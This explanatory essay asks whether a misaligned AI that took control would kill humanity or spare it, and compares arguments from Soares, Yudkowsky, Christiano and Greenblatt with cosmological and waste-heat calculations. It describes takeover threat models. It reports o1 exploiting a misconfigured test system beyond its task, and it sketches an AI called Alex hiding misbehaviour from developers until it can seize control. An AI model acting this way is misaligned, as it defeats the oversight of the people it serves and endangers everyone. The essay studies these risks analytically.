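# Would a misaligned AI that takes control kill humanity or spare it?

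## What the question asks

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems seize effectively all power over human affairs, against people's will. Researchers disagree about whether this will ever happen, and about what would become of the people alive at the time if it did. Some expect the AI to kill everyone. Others think many or most people would survive but have no say in what happens next.

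The question is what would happen to humanity if a misaligned AI took control. A person can think a takeover very unlikely and still be sure that it would kill everyone, or the reverse. The overall chance that humanity dies out this way is the chance of a takeover multiplied by the chance of extinction if one happens. People who disagree about both numbers can therefore reach the same overall estimate. Someone who gives takeover a 10% chance, and extinction a 50% chance if it happens, arrives at 5%, as does someone who gives takeover 50% and extinction 10%.

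### Takeover, misalignment and indifference

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt defines misaligned AIs as those that egregiously go against their developer's intentions and that no other group of humans controls. Takeover means that such AIs seize effectively all the power of Earth's civilisation. A general who conquers a country with obedient AI soldiers doesn't count, because a human still gives the orders. Greenblatt also excludes AIs that gain power by trading with humans and largely keep their deals, and futures in which digital people, such as emulated human minds, hold a significant share of power.

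Humanity could lose power without going extinct, but the philosopher Adam Bales points out in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that disempowerment and extinction are linked. Extinction more or less guarantees disempowerment, because an extinct species has no influence. Bales thinks disempowerment could also raise the risk of extinction, because people who care whether humanity continues now make many of the important decisions, and a takeover would remove that safeguard.

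A misaligned AI could also be indifferent to people, slightly concerned for them, or hostile. An indifferent AI would give no weight to whether humans live, and would kill or spare them depending on which helped its other goals. An AI with slight concern would use a tiny share of its resources, perhaps a billionth, to give existing humans what they want. A hostile AI would have goals that people's deaths directly serve, or that involve altering people so deeply that little of them remains. Greenblatt considers hostility unlikely but not negligible, because AIs train on so much material about humans that one could end up with odd preferences about them.

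Much confusion comes from treating these cases as one. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares, president of the AI safety organisation Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued only that a truly indifferent AI would destroy humanity. Many commenters doubted that a real AI would be truly indifferent, and Soares answered with some exasperation that this was a separate question.

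### The range of outcomes

An AI takeover might kill everyone. It might instead kill most people, say through war or an engineered plague, and leave scattered survivors. Or it might kill relatively few, with humans living on but never regaining meaningful influence over the future, which is called permanent disempowerment. The AI might also set aside a small protected share of resources for humans. How good that would be for them depends on what they get. Greenblatt notes that an AI could boil the oceans and still keep people alive in a shelter, while Soares allows that humans might get a spare asteroid or, with luck, a star.

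*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists several stranger possibilities. In one, the AI preserves a version of humanity that it has edited to its own taste. In another, it digitises every brain and leaves the copies alone in a simulated world, where the first to master the environment becomes dictator permanently. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not predictions. Greenblatt also allows for fates other than death that are as bad or worse.

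Philosophers often group the different outcomes of an AI takeover under one heading. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), a paper on the risks of general-purpose AI, applies the phrase "AGI takeover catastrophe" equally to loss of control over the future, loss of the capacity to lead flourishing lives, and extinction. Such a broad term makes sense for someone deciding whether to fear a takeover at all, but it doesn't help in working out who would be alive afterwards.

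The chance of extinction and the expected number of deaths are separate measures. A takeover that killed 99% of people would leave about 80 million survivors, so it would not be extinction. Greenblatt therefore gives both, a 25% chance of extinction and an expected death toll of about half of all people.

### Who counts as a survivor

Suppose an AI scans the brain of every living person, runs the copies on computers, and uses the bodies for raw material. Two hundred years later it switches the computers off. Did humanity die out, and if so, when?

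If only living bodies count, humanity died out at the start. Under Greenblatt's rules, a person who was uploaded (replaced by a running digital copy of their brain) counts as alive if they agreed to it or would accept it on reflection, and as dead otherwise. He calls the result extinction only if every human is dead within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. So if everyone had agreed to the scan, nobody died in the first year, but the shutdown in year 200 makes the outcome extinction. If the AI had waited until year 350 to shut the copies down, the outcome would count as survival.

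The other rules in Redwood Research's notes apply the same idea. People count as dead if an AI rewires their brains to make them approve of it. If humans make an informed choice to stop existing, or to turn themselves into something quite inhuman, that does not count as extinction. Greenblatt also excludes any new humans the AI later simulates who have no real connection to anyone alive now, so they do not offset the deaths.

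Others define survival and killing differently. Soares does not count it as survival if an AI replaces humanity with an optimised facsimile, and he is content to say "you'll die" even if aliens might later restore people from stored brain-states. One commenter on his post would not call it killing if an AI froze everyone's brains and revived them later, or if it let everyone live out a normal lifespan but no more children were born. But in the second case the last human would die a little over a century after the takeover, which is extinction on a literal reading of the 300-year rule.

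These differences matter because Greenblatt also thinks that maintaining uploads would take an AI far fewer resources than keeping bodies alive. The rules conflict on the ways of sparing people that need the fewest resources, so optimists and pessimists disagree partly because they classify the same outcomes differently.

### Three ideas behind the arguments

Most of the argument about extinction starts from two claims that *The Superintelligent Will*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), stated in their standard form. The first, the orthogonality thesis, holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A highly intelligent system could therefore care only about calculating digits of pi, or counting the grains of sand on one island. Bostrom borrows the philosopher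 Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it falls on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational in some deeper sense, but he could still be an excellent planner. Bostrom argues that even if some moral facts would motivate any fully rational being, a machine could likewise plan very well while lacking whatever faculty is needed to grasp them.

The thesis is about what is possible. Bostrom adds in a note that it doesn't establish which goals would be easy to build into a machine, and it doesn't show that an AI trained on human writing will end up with goals like these. It does mean that we can't assume an AI will be kind just because it is very clever.

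The other claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that some things are useful for so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's list includes staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, improving technology and acquiring resources. Resources matter most to the fate of humans. With mature technology, an AI could turn matter and energy into computers, defences, backups or nearly anything else. Even a modest goal may have no natural stopping point. An AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep using resources to recheck the count, as long as this didn't interfere with anything else it cared about. To an AI seeking resources and its own survival, humans are both possible threats and physical material.

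Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tested the second thesis for power, which covers most of the items on Bostrom's list. He represents an agent's goals as a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a score between 0 and 1. He supposes that we know nothing about those scores, so he treats the function as a random draw from a distribution that favours no outcome over another and rules no function out. Something is a convergent instrumental goal if an agent with goals drawn this way would more likely than not pursue it. Power meets this condition on several definitions of power. But Tarsney proves that no definition of power that meets it can rank every pair of options, so in many situations the thesis predicts nothing. It predicts more for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

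The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow accepts that there are convergent goals but denies that power is one of them. David Thorstad, also a philosopher, finds that the existing mathematical theorems on the subject do not support the worries people draw from them. Both objections mainly concern whether an AI would try to take over. They matter less here because the question assumes a takeover, though it remains open how strongly the AI would seek resources afterward.

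The third idea is a matter of scale. Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, worked out how much a civilisation starting from Earth could ever affect, given that the expansion of space keeps carrying distant galaxies out of reach. The answer is about 20 billion galaxies, with between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. His estimates of the power available at each scale give a sense of how little of this is Earth:

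| Source of power | Watts | Share of the reachable total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's current use | 1.2 × 10¹³ | 3 × 10⁻³⁴ |
| Sunlight that reaches Earth | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10⁻³⁰ |
| The Sun | 4 × 10²⁶ | 10⁻²⁰ |
| The Milky Way | 4 × 10³⁷ | 10⁻⁹ |
| Everything reachable | 4 × 10⁴⁶ | 1 |

A billionth of the reachable resources, the share usually used to illustrate slight concern for humanity, is the light of an entire galaxy. A year's delay would lose only about one part in 5 billion of those resources. The totals depend on the standard model of cosmology and on travel close to the speed of light. At a tenth of that speed, the reachable matter shrinks a thousandfold, but Earth would still be a tiny fraction of it.

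Both sides use these numbers. With this much to gain, an AI with open-ended goals has a strong reason to expand, and rapid expansion of mining and industry is one of the main things that could kill people. But the same figures mean that the AI would give up almost nothing by sparing Earth.

### Where the dispute came from

People who make the case for extinction often quote a line by Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI: the AI neither hates nor loves you, but "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". The economist Bryan Caplan (2016) quotes a later version in which Yudkowsky describes a living human as an opportunity cost to a machine whose goal is to make paperclips. In *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought the worry to a much wider audience, Bostrom suggested that "the default outcome of the creation of machine superintelligence is existential catastrophe" (quoted in Gallow).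 Existential catastrophe includes any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, so Bostrom's claim can be true even if everybody lives.

Between 2022 and 2024, people debated the narrower question separately, mostly on the internet forum LessWrong. Soares's 2023 post prompted some of this debate. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that sparing humans would take so few resources that even a tiny preference about them, in either direction, would outweigh the value of their atoms. He thought Soares had not addressed the main point of disagreement. Soares answered that whether humanity ends up with an asteroid or with nothing matters little compared with the loss of the rest of the universe. Another commenter objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed.

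*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* brought the question to the general public in September 2025. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the book's thesis is that building superhuman AI leads to loss of control by default. The book's title is blunter than the view stated in its online supplement. One page there, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, compares the title to shouting "you'll die" at a friend who is about to drink poison. The page disclaims complete certainty but still calls extinction overwhelmingly more likely. Critics replied at length, and 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists responses by Joe Carlsmith, by Will MacAskill, and by Matthew Barnett with two co-authors. A review in Lawfare called the thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions, none of which is whether a victorious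 AI would then kill everyone: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds a superhuman system.

There are four main positions on that point. Yudkowsky and Soares, in the supplement's *Resources for Chapter 5*, hold that humans are almost never the most efficient means to an end and that an AI is unlikely to care about them even slightly, so it would use up what they need to live. Christiano and Greenblatt answer that keeping humans alive would take so little of the AI's resources that slight concern could well be enough. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues from self-interest that even a selfish and stronger AI can do better by trading with people, or taking part of what they produce, than by plundering them. Some, including Greenblatt, think that other powerful beings, such as aliens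 the AI expects to meet, might reward it for keeping humans alive.

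## The case that an AI indifferent to humans would kill everyone

The best-known argument for extinction concerns an AI that doesn't care at all whether humans live. Soares gave the core of it in *But why would the AI kill us?*, Yudkowsky defended one step at length in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), and their book and its online supplement fill in the rest. Laid out as premises, it goes like this:

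1. The AI gives no weight to whether humans live.
2. However much matter and energy the AI already has, more would serve its goals at least slightly better.
3. Earth's land, air, water and sunlight are worth more to the AI than the effort of taking them.
4. Nobody can stop it.
5. Using those resources on the scale open to an advanced AI would leave Earth unable to support people.

It follows that everyone dies, even though the AI is not hostile to them. The argument doesn't need a separate premise that nobody can stop the AI, because a takeover already means that. It does assume that the AI is indifferent to humans, and it gives no support for that assumption. Soares and Yudkowsky believe the AI would be indifferent because of how they think AIs acquire their goals. Soares also thinks an AI would kill people to stop them from building a rival, which is a separate argument from the one about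 resources.

Writing for readers in international relations, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) make the case much more cautiously in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* than *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* does. Their main concern is that a superintelligent AI could harm people as a by-product of pursuing its goals, for example by consuming resources that people need. They borrow Stephen Hawking's comparison with someone who floods an anthill to build a hydroelectric project. But they think it uncertain whether an AI's goals would conflict with human ones in this way, and they conclude only that losing control could endanger human survival.

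### How industrial expansion could make Earth uninhabitable

An AI that wanted more energy and material would start on Earth, because the factories and power plants are there. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) predicts that machines that build copies of themselves could make the planet uninhabitable "within a few months" through waste products and heat. Christiano thinks extinction is much less likely than MIRI does, but he also takes the by-products of rapid industrialisation seriously and considers them a more plausible danger than anything the AI might do to the Sun.

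The problem with heat is that nearly all the energy a machine uses ends up as warmth, and a planet can shed warmth only by radiating it into space, which it does faster when it is hotter. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, worked out what this means for any technological civilisation on an Earth-like planet. Their formula for the warming ΔT is

ΔT / T₀ = (1 + 4Q / ((1 − A)S))^¼ − 1

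where T₀ is the present average surface temperature (288 kelvin, or 15°C), Q is the waste heat released per square metre of the planet, S is the strength of incoming sunlight (1,360 watts per square metre) and A is the share of it that Earth reflects (about 0.3). Today Q is only about 0.04 watts per square metre. The greenhouse gases that people have added to the air trap 2.7, nearly 70 times as much, so waste heat hardly matters yet. Solving the formula for Q shows how much growth it would take to reach the three levels of warming that Balbi and Lingam discuss:

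| Warming | Likely effect | Energy use compared with today | Doublings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6°C | Possible worldwide collapse of biodiversity, if the warming is fast | 500 times | 9 |
| 12°C | Large areas too hot for placental mammals, including humans | 1,050 times | 10 |
| 42°C | A "moist greenhouse", in which the planet can lose much of its water | 4,300 times | 12 |

Twelve degrees of warming would not kill everyone, since people might survive near the poles or in cooled shelters. But after only two more doublings, the planet would be losing its oceans. The formula also leaves out changes in the atmosphere, so an AI that expanded by burning coal and gas would reach these temperatures sooner.

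Human energy use has grown by about 2% a year since about 1800, and at that rate ten doublings take some 350 years. An AI-run economy that doubled every year would get there in a decade. To do it in a few months, as MIRI suggests, industry would have to double about every ten days. It would actually have to double faster than that, because the formula gives the temperature at which the planet would eventually settle, and oceans are slow to warm. Nobody has a good estimate of how fast such an economy could grow. *The industrial explosion*, an essay that traces AI-run industry from AI-directed human workers through to nanotechnology, warns that any claim about speed depends on many assumptions. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, a page of the supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares call the book's technologies speculative but think it is easier to predict that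 a superintelligent AI's technology would run close to physical limits. So "a few months" is the weakest part of the claim, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. If no one can stop the AI, the growth would kill everyone whether it took four months or forty years.

Earth has enough fuel for an AI to overheat the planet, but only if the AI can use fusion. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026), which is about ordinary growth in energy demand rather than an AI takeover, estimates the energy available on Earth. At the rate of use that warms Earth by 12°C, all the coal, oil, gas and uranium would last just under a year, while the heavy hydrogen in seawater, which fusion reactors could burn, would last more than 20 million years. Without fusion, the AI would need power beamed down from space. Solar panels on the ground add much less heat, because most of the light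 they catch would have warmed the Earth anyway. Covering the whole planet in perfectly black panels would warm it by about 27°C, but it would also leave no land to farm, so people would starve whatever the temperature.

The energy in living things is the smallest gain for the AI. Soares recalls, from memory and without rechecking, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. If he is right, everything alive on Earth holds as much energy as the Sun gives off in less than half a millisecond. That would be negligible to an AI that had already captured the Sun, but it might save some time for one still building its first factories. Soares thinks time matters most because galaxies are continually moving beyond reach. On Ord's estimates, a year's delay puts about four galaxies out of reach, so saving ten days would gain the AI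 around a tenth of a galaxy, or billions of stars. Christiano considers the energy in the biosphere negligible compared with what an AI would give up by keeping Earth livable. He is right about the size, but an AI with no concern for humans has no reason to forgo even a tiny gain. People would also die if the AI took the water, the air or the farmland, even if it had no use for their bodies.

An AI that moved into space could also build a Dyson swarm, a vast number of collectors that capture most of the Sun's light. Soares says that Earth would then freeze. It might not, because the collectors would have to get rid of the energy they absorbed, and a swarm inside Earth's orbit would radiate infrared that might keep the planet fairly warm. Yudkowsky says, more carefully, that Earth would lose the light that the swarm hadn't turned into infrared. Crops can't grow in infrared light, so most people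 would starve even if nobody froze. Survivors with nuclear reactors and electric lamps could grow some food if the AI left them the reactors.

Waste heat would probably make Earth uninhabitable long before a swarm blocked the Sun. Nachtrieb and Smith take the recent growth in AI's electricity demand, about 15% a year, and apply it to all energy use. At that rate, waste heat would bring Earth's surface to boiling point after 67 years, and demand would match the Sun's entire output after about 200 years. Faster growth would shorten both periods by the same proportion. Industry that stayed on Earth would boil the planet in about a third of the time needed to complete a swarm, which supports Christiano's ranking of the two dangers. An AI that moved its heavy industry into space early could reverse the order.

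### Why the AI would take Earth as well as everything else

Space holds vastly more resources than Earth, but Soares argues that this wouldn't give an indifferent AI a reason to mine asteroids and leave people alone. The AI would still gain from harvesting the biosphere if that yielded more energy than it used, and it could harvest the Sun's energy as well.

The book's supplement uses chimpanzees to make the same point in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* Both species of chimpanzee are endangered, although almost nobody wishes them harm and many people work to protect them. Humans cleared chimpanzee forests because they wanted that land too, even though they already had plenty.

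The reply has some merit. A machine mining Earth can't also be mining an asteroid, so at first an AI with few machines would have to choose. But Earth is the obvious choice at that stage, since everything the AI owns is there. Once its machines can copy themselves, their number is no longer much of a limit. Lifting material out of Earth's strong gravity takes a lot of energy, so the AI might reasonably strip the asteroids first. That would give people more time, but the AI would still have a use for Earth's material when the easier sources ran low.

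### What the price of Earth's sunlight shows

An AI with a Dyson swarm would have to leave a gap in the swarm for sunlight to reach Earth, which would mean giving up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. Earth blocks a disc of sunlight with area πR², where R is its radius, and at Earth's distance d the Sun's light has spread over a sphere with area 4πd². Earth's share is therefore R²/4d², which is 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ for a radius of 6,370 kilometres and a distance of about 150 million kilometres.

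Yudkowsky compared this with the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire. The same share of that fortune is about $77. Arnault wouldn't notice losing $77, but he won't give it to someone just because they ask. Yudkowsky was answering the claim that a superintelligent AI will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. He attributes that claim to effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go as fast as possible. He separately denies that people could trade for the sunlight.

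The comparison works against that claim, because a low price is no reason to buy something you don't want. Yudkowsky argues that whether Arnault would spend $77 on something depends almost entirely on whether he wants to, and very little on the size of his fortune. Random generosity wouldn't help either. If Arnault gave away his money in $77 gifts, he would run out after about 2.2 billion of them, and there are far more than 2.2 billion things he could spend $77 on.

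Yudkowsky's comparison isn't evidence that an AI would have no motive to spare Earth, and he doesn't offer it as such. He says he doesn't mean that Arnault has never done any good. Many readers will feel that Arnault would hand over $77 to keep eight billion people alive. They are probably right, but only because they assume he has some concern for those people. Whether an AI would have any such concern depends on its goals, which can't be inferred from facts about the solar system.

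Yudkowsky adds that an AI that did care about humans could spare them even in a much smaller solar system. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth. As a share of the Sun's output, that is equivalent to about a thirtieth of a cent out of Arnault's fortune. The figure covers only what bodies burn, and growing the food takes far more. The energy needed is tiny either way, so anyone who expects extinction has to argue from the AI's indifference rather than from the energy it would save.

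### Why the AI would not stop at enough

The argument also fails if the AI wants only modest resources. Yudkowsky acknowledges that his case depends on some AI wanting all the sunlight, not just a few gigawatts of it.

Part of his answer is that commercial pressure would eventually produce an ambitious AI. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would call that a failure and build another, and so would its competitors. This is a good reason to expect that ambitious AIs will exist. It is less clear that an ambitious AI would be the one to take over, although an AI content with a solar panel would have little reason to try.

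Yudkowsky also argues that training an AI on hard problems makes it persistent. He gives the example of o1, a 2024 OpenAI model, in a security test that required it to break into a program and read a hidden piece of text. The program failed to start because of a fault in the test. o1 searched the network and found a badly configured control system on the machine running the test. It used that system to start a new copy of the program with an instruction to print the hidden text, then read the answer in the logs. OpenAI had trained o1 by reinforcing chains of reasoning that ended in correct answers, and in the process the model had learned to notice errors, back up and try another approach. Yudkowsky doubts that there is an equally simple version of o1 that solves hard problems this way but gives up when a test is broken. He compares it with the chess program Stockfish, which fights for every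 pawn. A programmer could write a version that gives pawns away once a win is certain, but it would be more complicated.

This is decent evidence that capable AIs will find routes to their goals that nobody planned for, and there is more recent evidence too. Rendall and colleagues say that AIs already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward, and cite August 2026 reports on a hacking incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face. But an AI that persists until it reaches its goal won't necessarily want more afterwards. o1 got the hidden text and had no further use for the network. Stockfish doesn't go on collecting pawns after checkmate. An AI would need the whole Sun only if it had a goal it could never finish.

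Developers might try to build a satisficer, an AI that stops when the result is good enough. In *Can we just make it lazy?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that satisficing AIs "aren't a stable equilibrium". They give the example of a very lazy person who could easily create a hard-working servant to do everything for them from then on, which might well be the laziest option. Similarly, an AI that only wanted to get a job done might build a successor that never lets up, or rewrite itself into one.

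Suppose the AI is a satisficer that will accept any plan with at least a 99% chance of success. It could do the job itself, with a 99.2% chance, or build a successor that never stops optimising, with a 99.9% chance. Both plans pass, and its goal favours neither. *Unoptimised vs antioptimised*, a LessWrong post on this problem, rightly concludes that a satisficer might optimise the universe, since nothing penalises it for doing so, but would be equally content to achieve its goal lazily. A safe design would have to score the lazy plan higher, which is hard to specify because so many small actions, such as creating a helper AI, could lead to the universe being optimised anyway. The argument therefore shows that a satisficer might build a successor that never stops optimising, but not that it probably would. The AI would also have a reason not to build one, because it might fail, as its human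 developers did, to give its successor the goals it intended.

The most general reason the supplement gives is that a single open-ended goal is enough to make an AI always want more resources. A person may need only so much oxygen, but if they always want to make the world better, their wants never run out. Similarly, if an AI's total satisfaction is the sum of many parts, and every part but one levels off as resources grow, the total still rises with every extra unit of resources. The more complicated an AI's goals are, the more likely it is that at least one never levels off. A goal that looks finite may also be open-ended, as with Bostrom's AI that keeps recounting its 32 paperclips. An AI that wanted only to paint a particular car red could go on to build defences around it, in case distant aliens came to repaint it millions of years later.

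The logic is sound, but it doesn't show how strongly the AI wants more. Once the chance that the car is red reaches 99.9999%, using the rest of the universe can raise it by at most one in a million. A fully indifferent AI would still act on a motive that weak because it has no reason not to, but almost any competing preference would outweigh it. The same reasoning can also favour survival, because an AI with many messy goals is more likely to have one that concerns people, as well as one whose returns from extra resources never level off.

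A more direct objection is that training may not produce open-ended goals at all. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* suggests that some of the unintended preferences AIs pick up could be like hunger. Evolution made people care a great deal about food, yet a modest amount satisfies them. Hunger is compatible with being a good person, but it becomes dangerous when people have to lie or steal to eat. The essay proposes that developers give AIs what they want when doing so takes little. It also describes how an AI could take over the world even if it wants very little from it. In this scenario, developers keep punishing the misbehaviour they catch in an AI called Alex. Alex learns to hide it better, until it is confident enough to seize permanent control for the sake of its reward.

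Yudkowsky and Soares reply that useful AIs won't stay modest. In *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?* they observe that many people who seem lazy turn greedy for resources in a board game, and may lack easy opportunities more than ambition. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* they predict that training an AI to be lazy would change it only superficially, and that the change would wear off as the AI grew smarter and modified itself. They argue that a mind built to push the world in some direction is simpler and more stable than one built to push a little and then stop. They present this as a recurring lesson of past research, and they word it as a prediction. Their argument depends heavily on this prediction, which no one has been able to test on a superintelligent AI.

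They also argue that limiting the AI's wants would not be enough to save people. An AI that would be content with a few solar systems still begins on Earth, and the most straightforward way for it to reach the others is to use up Earth's resources first. If it cares nothing for humans, it won't try to spare them. How much the AI wants therefore matters a great deal. The supplement's example of a modest AI could mostly satisfy its goals with the output of a single nuclear power plant, about a gigawatt. Warming Earth by 12°C would take roughly 20 million times as much waste heat. An AI could want thousands of power plants and still leave the planet livable, but one that wanted a whole solar system would reach a lethal level of waste heat almost at the start.

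## The case that slight concern for humans would be enough to save them

An AI that cared nothing for people would kill them for any gain, however small. Christiano and Greenblatt largely accept this. But they think slight concern would be enough for an AI to spare people, because it would give up so little by doing so. Carl Shulman, who researches the long-run effects of advanced AI, agrees.

Suppose sparing people would take a share c of all the resources the AI could ever have, and the AI would give up to a share w to keep them alive. It spares them if w is larger than c. Soares's argument covers the case where w is zero. Christiano guesses that c is between a billionth and a trillionth, so people would still live even if w were very close to zero. The same arithmetic applies if the AI dislikes humans. An AI willing to give up a billionth of its resources to be rid of them would kill them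 even if their atoms were worthless to it.

The chimpanzees in the last section are not a counterexample, because their forests were worth a good deal to the people who cleared them. Saving every chimpanzee would have cost humanity more than a billionth of its income.

### What a delay costs

For the AI, the main disadvantage of sparing humans is delay. If it keeps Earth livable, or stops to move people somewhere safe, it starts expanding into space a little later than it could have, and some galaxies pass out of reach in the meantime. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt expects the delay to be under a month, and very likely under a year. He estimates that the AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach.

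Ord's estimate of how fast the reachable universe shrinks, one part in 5 billion a year, makes it possible to check this. For short delays the loss is proportional to the time:

| Delay | Share of reachable resources lost |
| --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 1 day | 5 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 1 month | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ (one part in 60 billion) |
| 1 year | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ (one part in 5 billion) |
| 5 years | 10⁻⁹ (a billionth) |
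| 5,000 years | 10⁻⁶ (a millionth) |

So Greenblatt's figure is cautious, since the delay would have to last five years for the loss to reach a billionth. Christiano guesses the delay would be closer to a month than a year, and adds that it should be hours or days if MIRI is right about how quickly an AI could develop new technology. This is a problem for MIRI, because the faster an AI can build things, the less time it loses by building shelters first.

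The result doesn't depend much on how far the AI can travel. Ord finds that the proportional loss is about the same for any speed between 2% and 100% of the speed of light. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on futures in which humans survive without power, counts about 4 billion galaxies that a civilisation could colonise, a fifth of Ord's total. But if fewer galaxies are reachable, fewer move out of reach each year. Delay also uses up stars' fuel. A star like the Sun lasts around ten billion years, so it burns about one part in ten billion of its fuel each year, which perhaps increases the total loss by half.

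Ord also points out that waiting a year would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of a successful launch by one part in 5 billion. An AI that spent an extra week testing its first probes would accept a loss of a few trillionths as an ordinary precaution.

### The price of each way of keeping people alive

The AI could preserve Earth, wreck it and keep people in shelters, or scan everyone's brain and keep only the uploads. Greenblatt ranks these options by how much the AI would have to give up, from most to least. The delays in this table are his rough guesses, taken from the notes and the discussion that followed. The shares in the first two rows come from Ord's rate.

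| Option | Likely delay | Share of reachable resources lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preserve Earth and do more of the growth in space | Probably under a year, at most about three | Under 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, at most 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Keep people in shelters on a ruined Earth | Probably under a month, at most about a year | Under 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹, at most 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Keep uploads only | No separate estimate | About 10⁻¹² |

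An AI willing to give up a billionth of its resources could therefore choose any of the options, including leaving Earth intact. Giving up a trillionth would allow a delay of less than two days, which might be enough for uploads but probably not for shelters. Christiano similarly thinks that the difference between a living body and a stored copy matters when the AI's concern is around a trillionth, but that at a billionth nobody has to die.

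Sheltering people is quick because the AI can do most of the work without slowing its expansion. As Greenblatt describes it, the AI expands at full speed until it has enough industry to build the shelters, then builds them and moves people in. If heat or pollution would kill people before they were all inside, it pauses its expansion until they are. On the waste-heat figures in the last section, industry could use several hundred times as much energy as humanity does now before the heat became deadly on a large scale. By the time the AI had to pause, it would therefore have plenty of machines for the job.

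The shelters would also need power. Eight billion bodies run on 800 gigawatts of food energy, and growing that food under lamps would take far more. If lamps and crops together turned half a percent of the electricity into food energy, feeding everyone would take 160 terawatts, about 13 times humanity's present energy use. That is still only about one part in 2.5 trillion of the Sun's output.

These ongoing losses hardly matter compared with the delay. The Sun supplies about 10⁻²⁰ of the power in the reachable universe, so a patient AI would lose as much by giving humans the whole Sun permanently as it would from a delay of 1.6 milliseconds. Greenblatt also considers the long-run loss from giving people a star negligible. Nearly all of the loss comes at the start, while the AI is still on Earth and in a hurry to leave.

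People might also need guarding. Soares thinks an AI would rather kill them than risk their building a rival. Shulman replies that the AI could assign several superintelligent guards to each person, and that running the guards would take little energy compared with keeping the person alive. Even if each person's guards used 1,000 watts, the total would be 8 terawatts, a twentieth of the power for growing food. One critic answered that the guards might have to work for 10³⁶ years, long enough for somebody to figure out in their head how to build an AI. If that is a real danger, the remaining risk would matter more to the AI than the electricity.

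Storing people as brain scans may not be much easier for the AI than keeping them in shelters. Greenblatt put the difference at somewhere between nothing and a factor of a thousand. This surprised a reader of his notes, since a stored scan needs no food or room. Greenblatt explained that the AI has to find and gather people before they die in either case, which causes most of the delay.

### Keeping the Sun shining on Earth

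Preserving Earth would become harder still once the AI started to build a Dyson swarm. Earth catches only about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, but the swarm would need a gap to let that light through, and the gap would have to follow Earth around its orbit. Collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster than Earth, so they couldn't simply keep pace with it. In a note to *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares say that such a gap would be physically possible but hard to arrange. The AI would also have to aim the collectors' infrared radiation away from Earth, or the planet would overheat.

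Drescher (2026), in *Welfare Biology and AI*, considers a swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun. The simplest fixed design leaves a ring permanently open, so that Earth has daylight throughout its orbit. Seen from the Sun, Earth is about 0.005 degrees wide. A ring of that width covers about 4 parts in 100,000 of the sphere, roughly 100,000 times the area of a gap that follows Earth.

The true figure is higher, because this calculation treats the Sun as a point, while sunlight reaches Earth from the Sun's whole face. A ring that let all of that light through would have to be about 850,000 kilometres wide at Mercury's distance, or 0.7% of the sphere. But 0.7% of one star is less than 10⁻²² of the reachable total, far less than the AI would lose from even a second's delay. So the wider ring doesn't change the conclusion for an AI that means to spread across the universe.

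The sunlight left for Earth would matter to an AI whose ambitions end at the solar system, because 0.7% of the Sun's output is 0.7% of nearly everything it could have. Even Drescher's smaller ring would give up 40,000 times as much as a billionth. Keeping people in shelters would take far fewer resources than leaving Earth its daylight. People would have time to move, because on the estimate Drescher uses, building the swarm from Mercury's material takes 31 years, and Earth's sunlight hardly changes for the first 27. Drescher also notes that somebody would have to maintain the gap, because collectors fail and drift. If the AI lost interest, the swarm would gradually begin to block Earth's light.

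Leaving a gap for sunlight to reach Earth would not help if the AI took the Sun apart. *On Eating the Sun*, an essay about what a very advanced civilisation would do with the solar system, argues that this will probably happen within 10,000 years, because the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years. In the long run, an AI that spared the Sun would give up only one star. Early on, it could lose more. If it needed the Sun's mass to expand further, and otherwise had to wait until its machines reached the next star, 4.25 light years away, the delay would be over four years even at the speed of light. It would lose just under a billionth of the resources it could ever reach, or more than eight billionths if the machines travelled at a tenth of that speed. An AI with slight concern for humans might therefore take the Sun apart and house people somewhere else.

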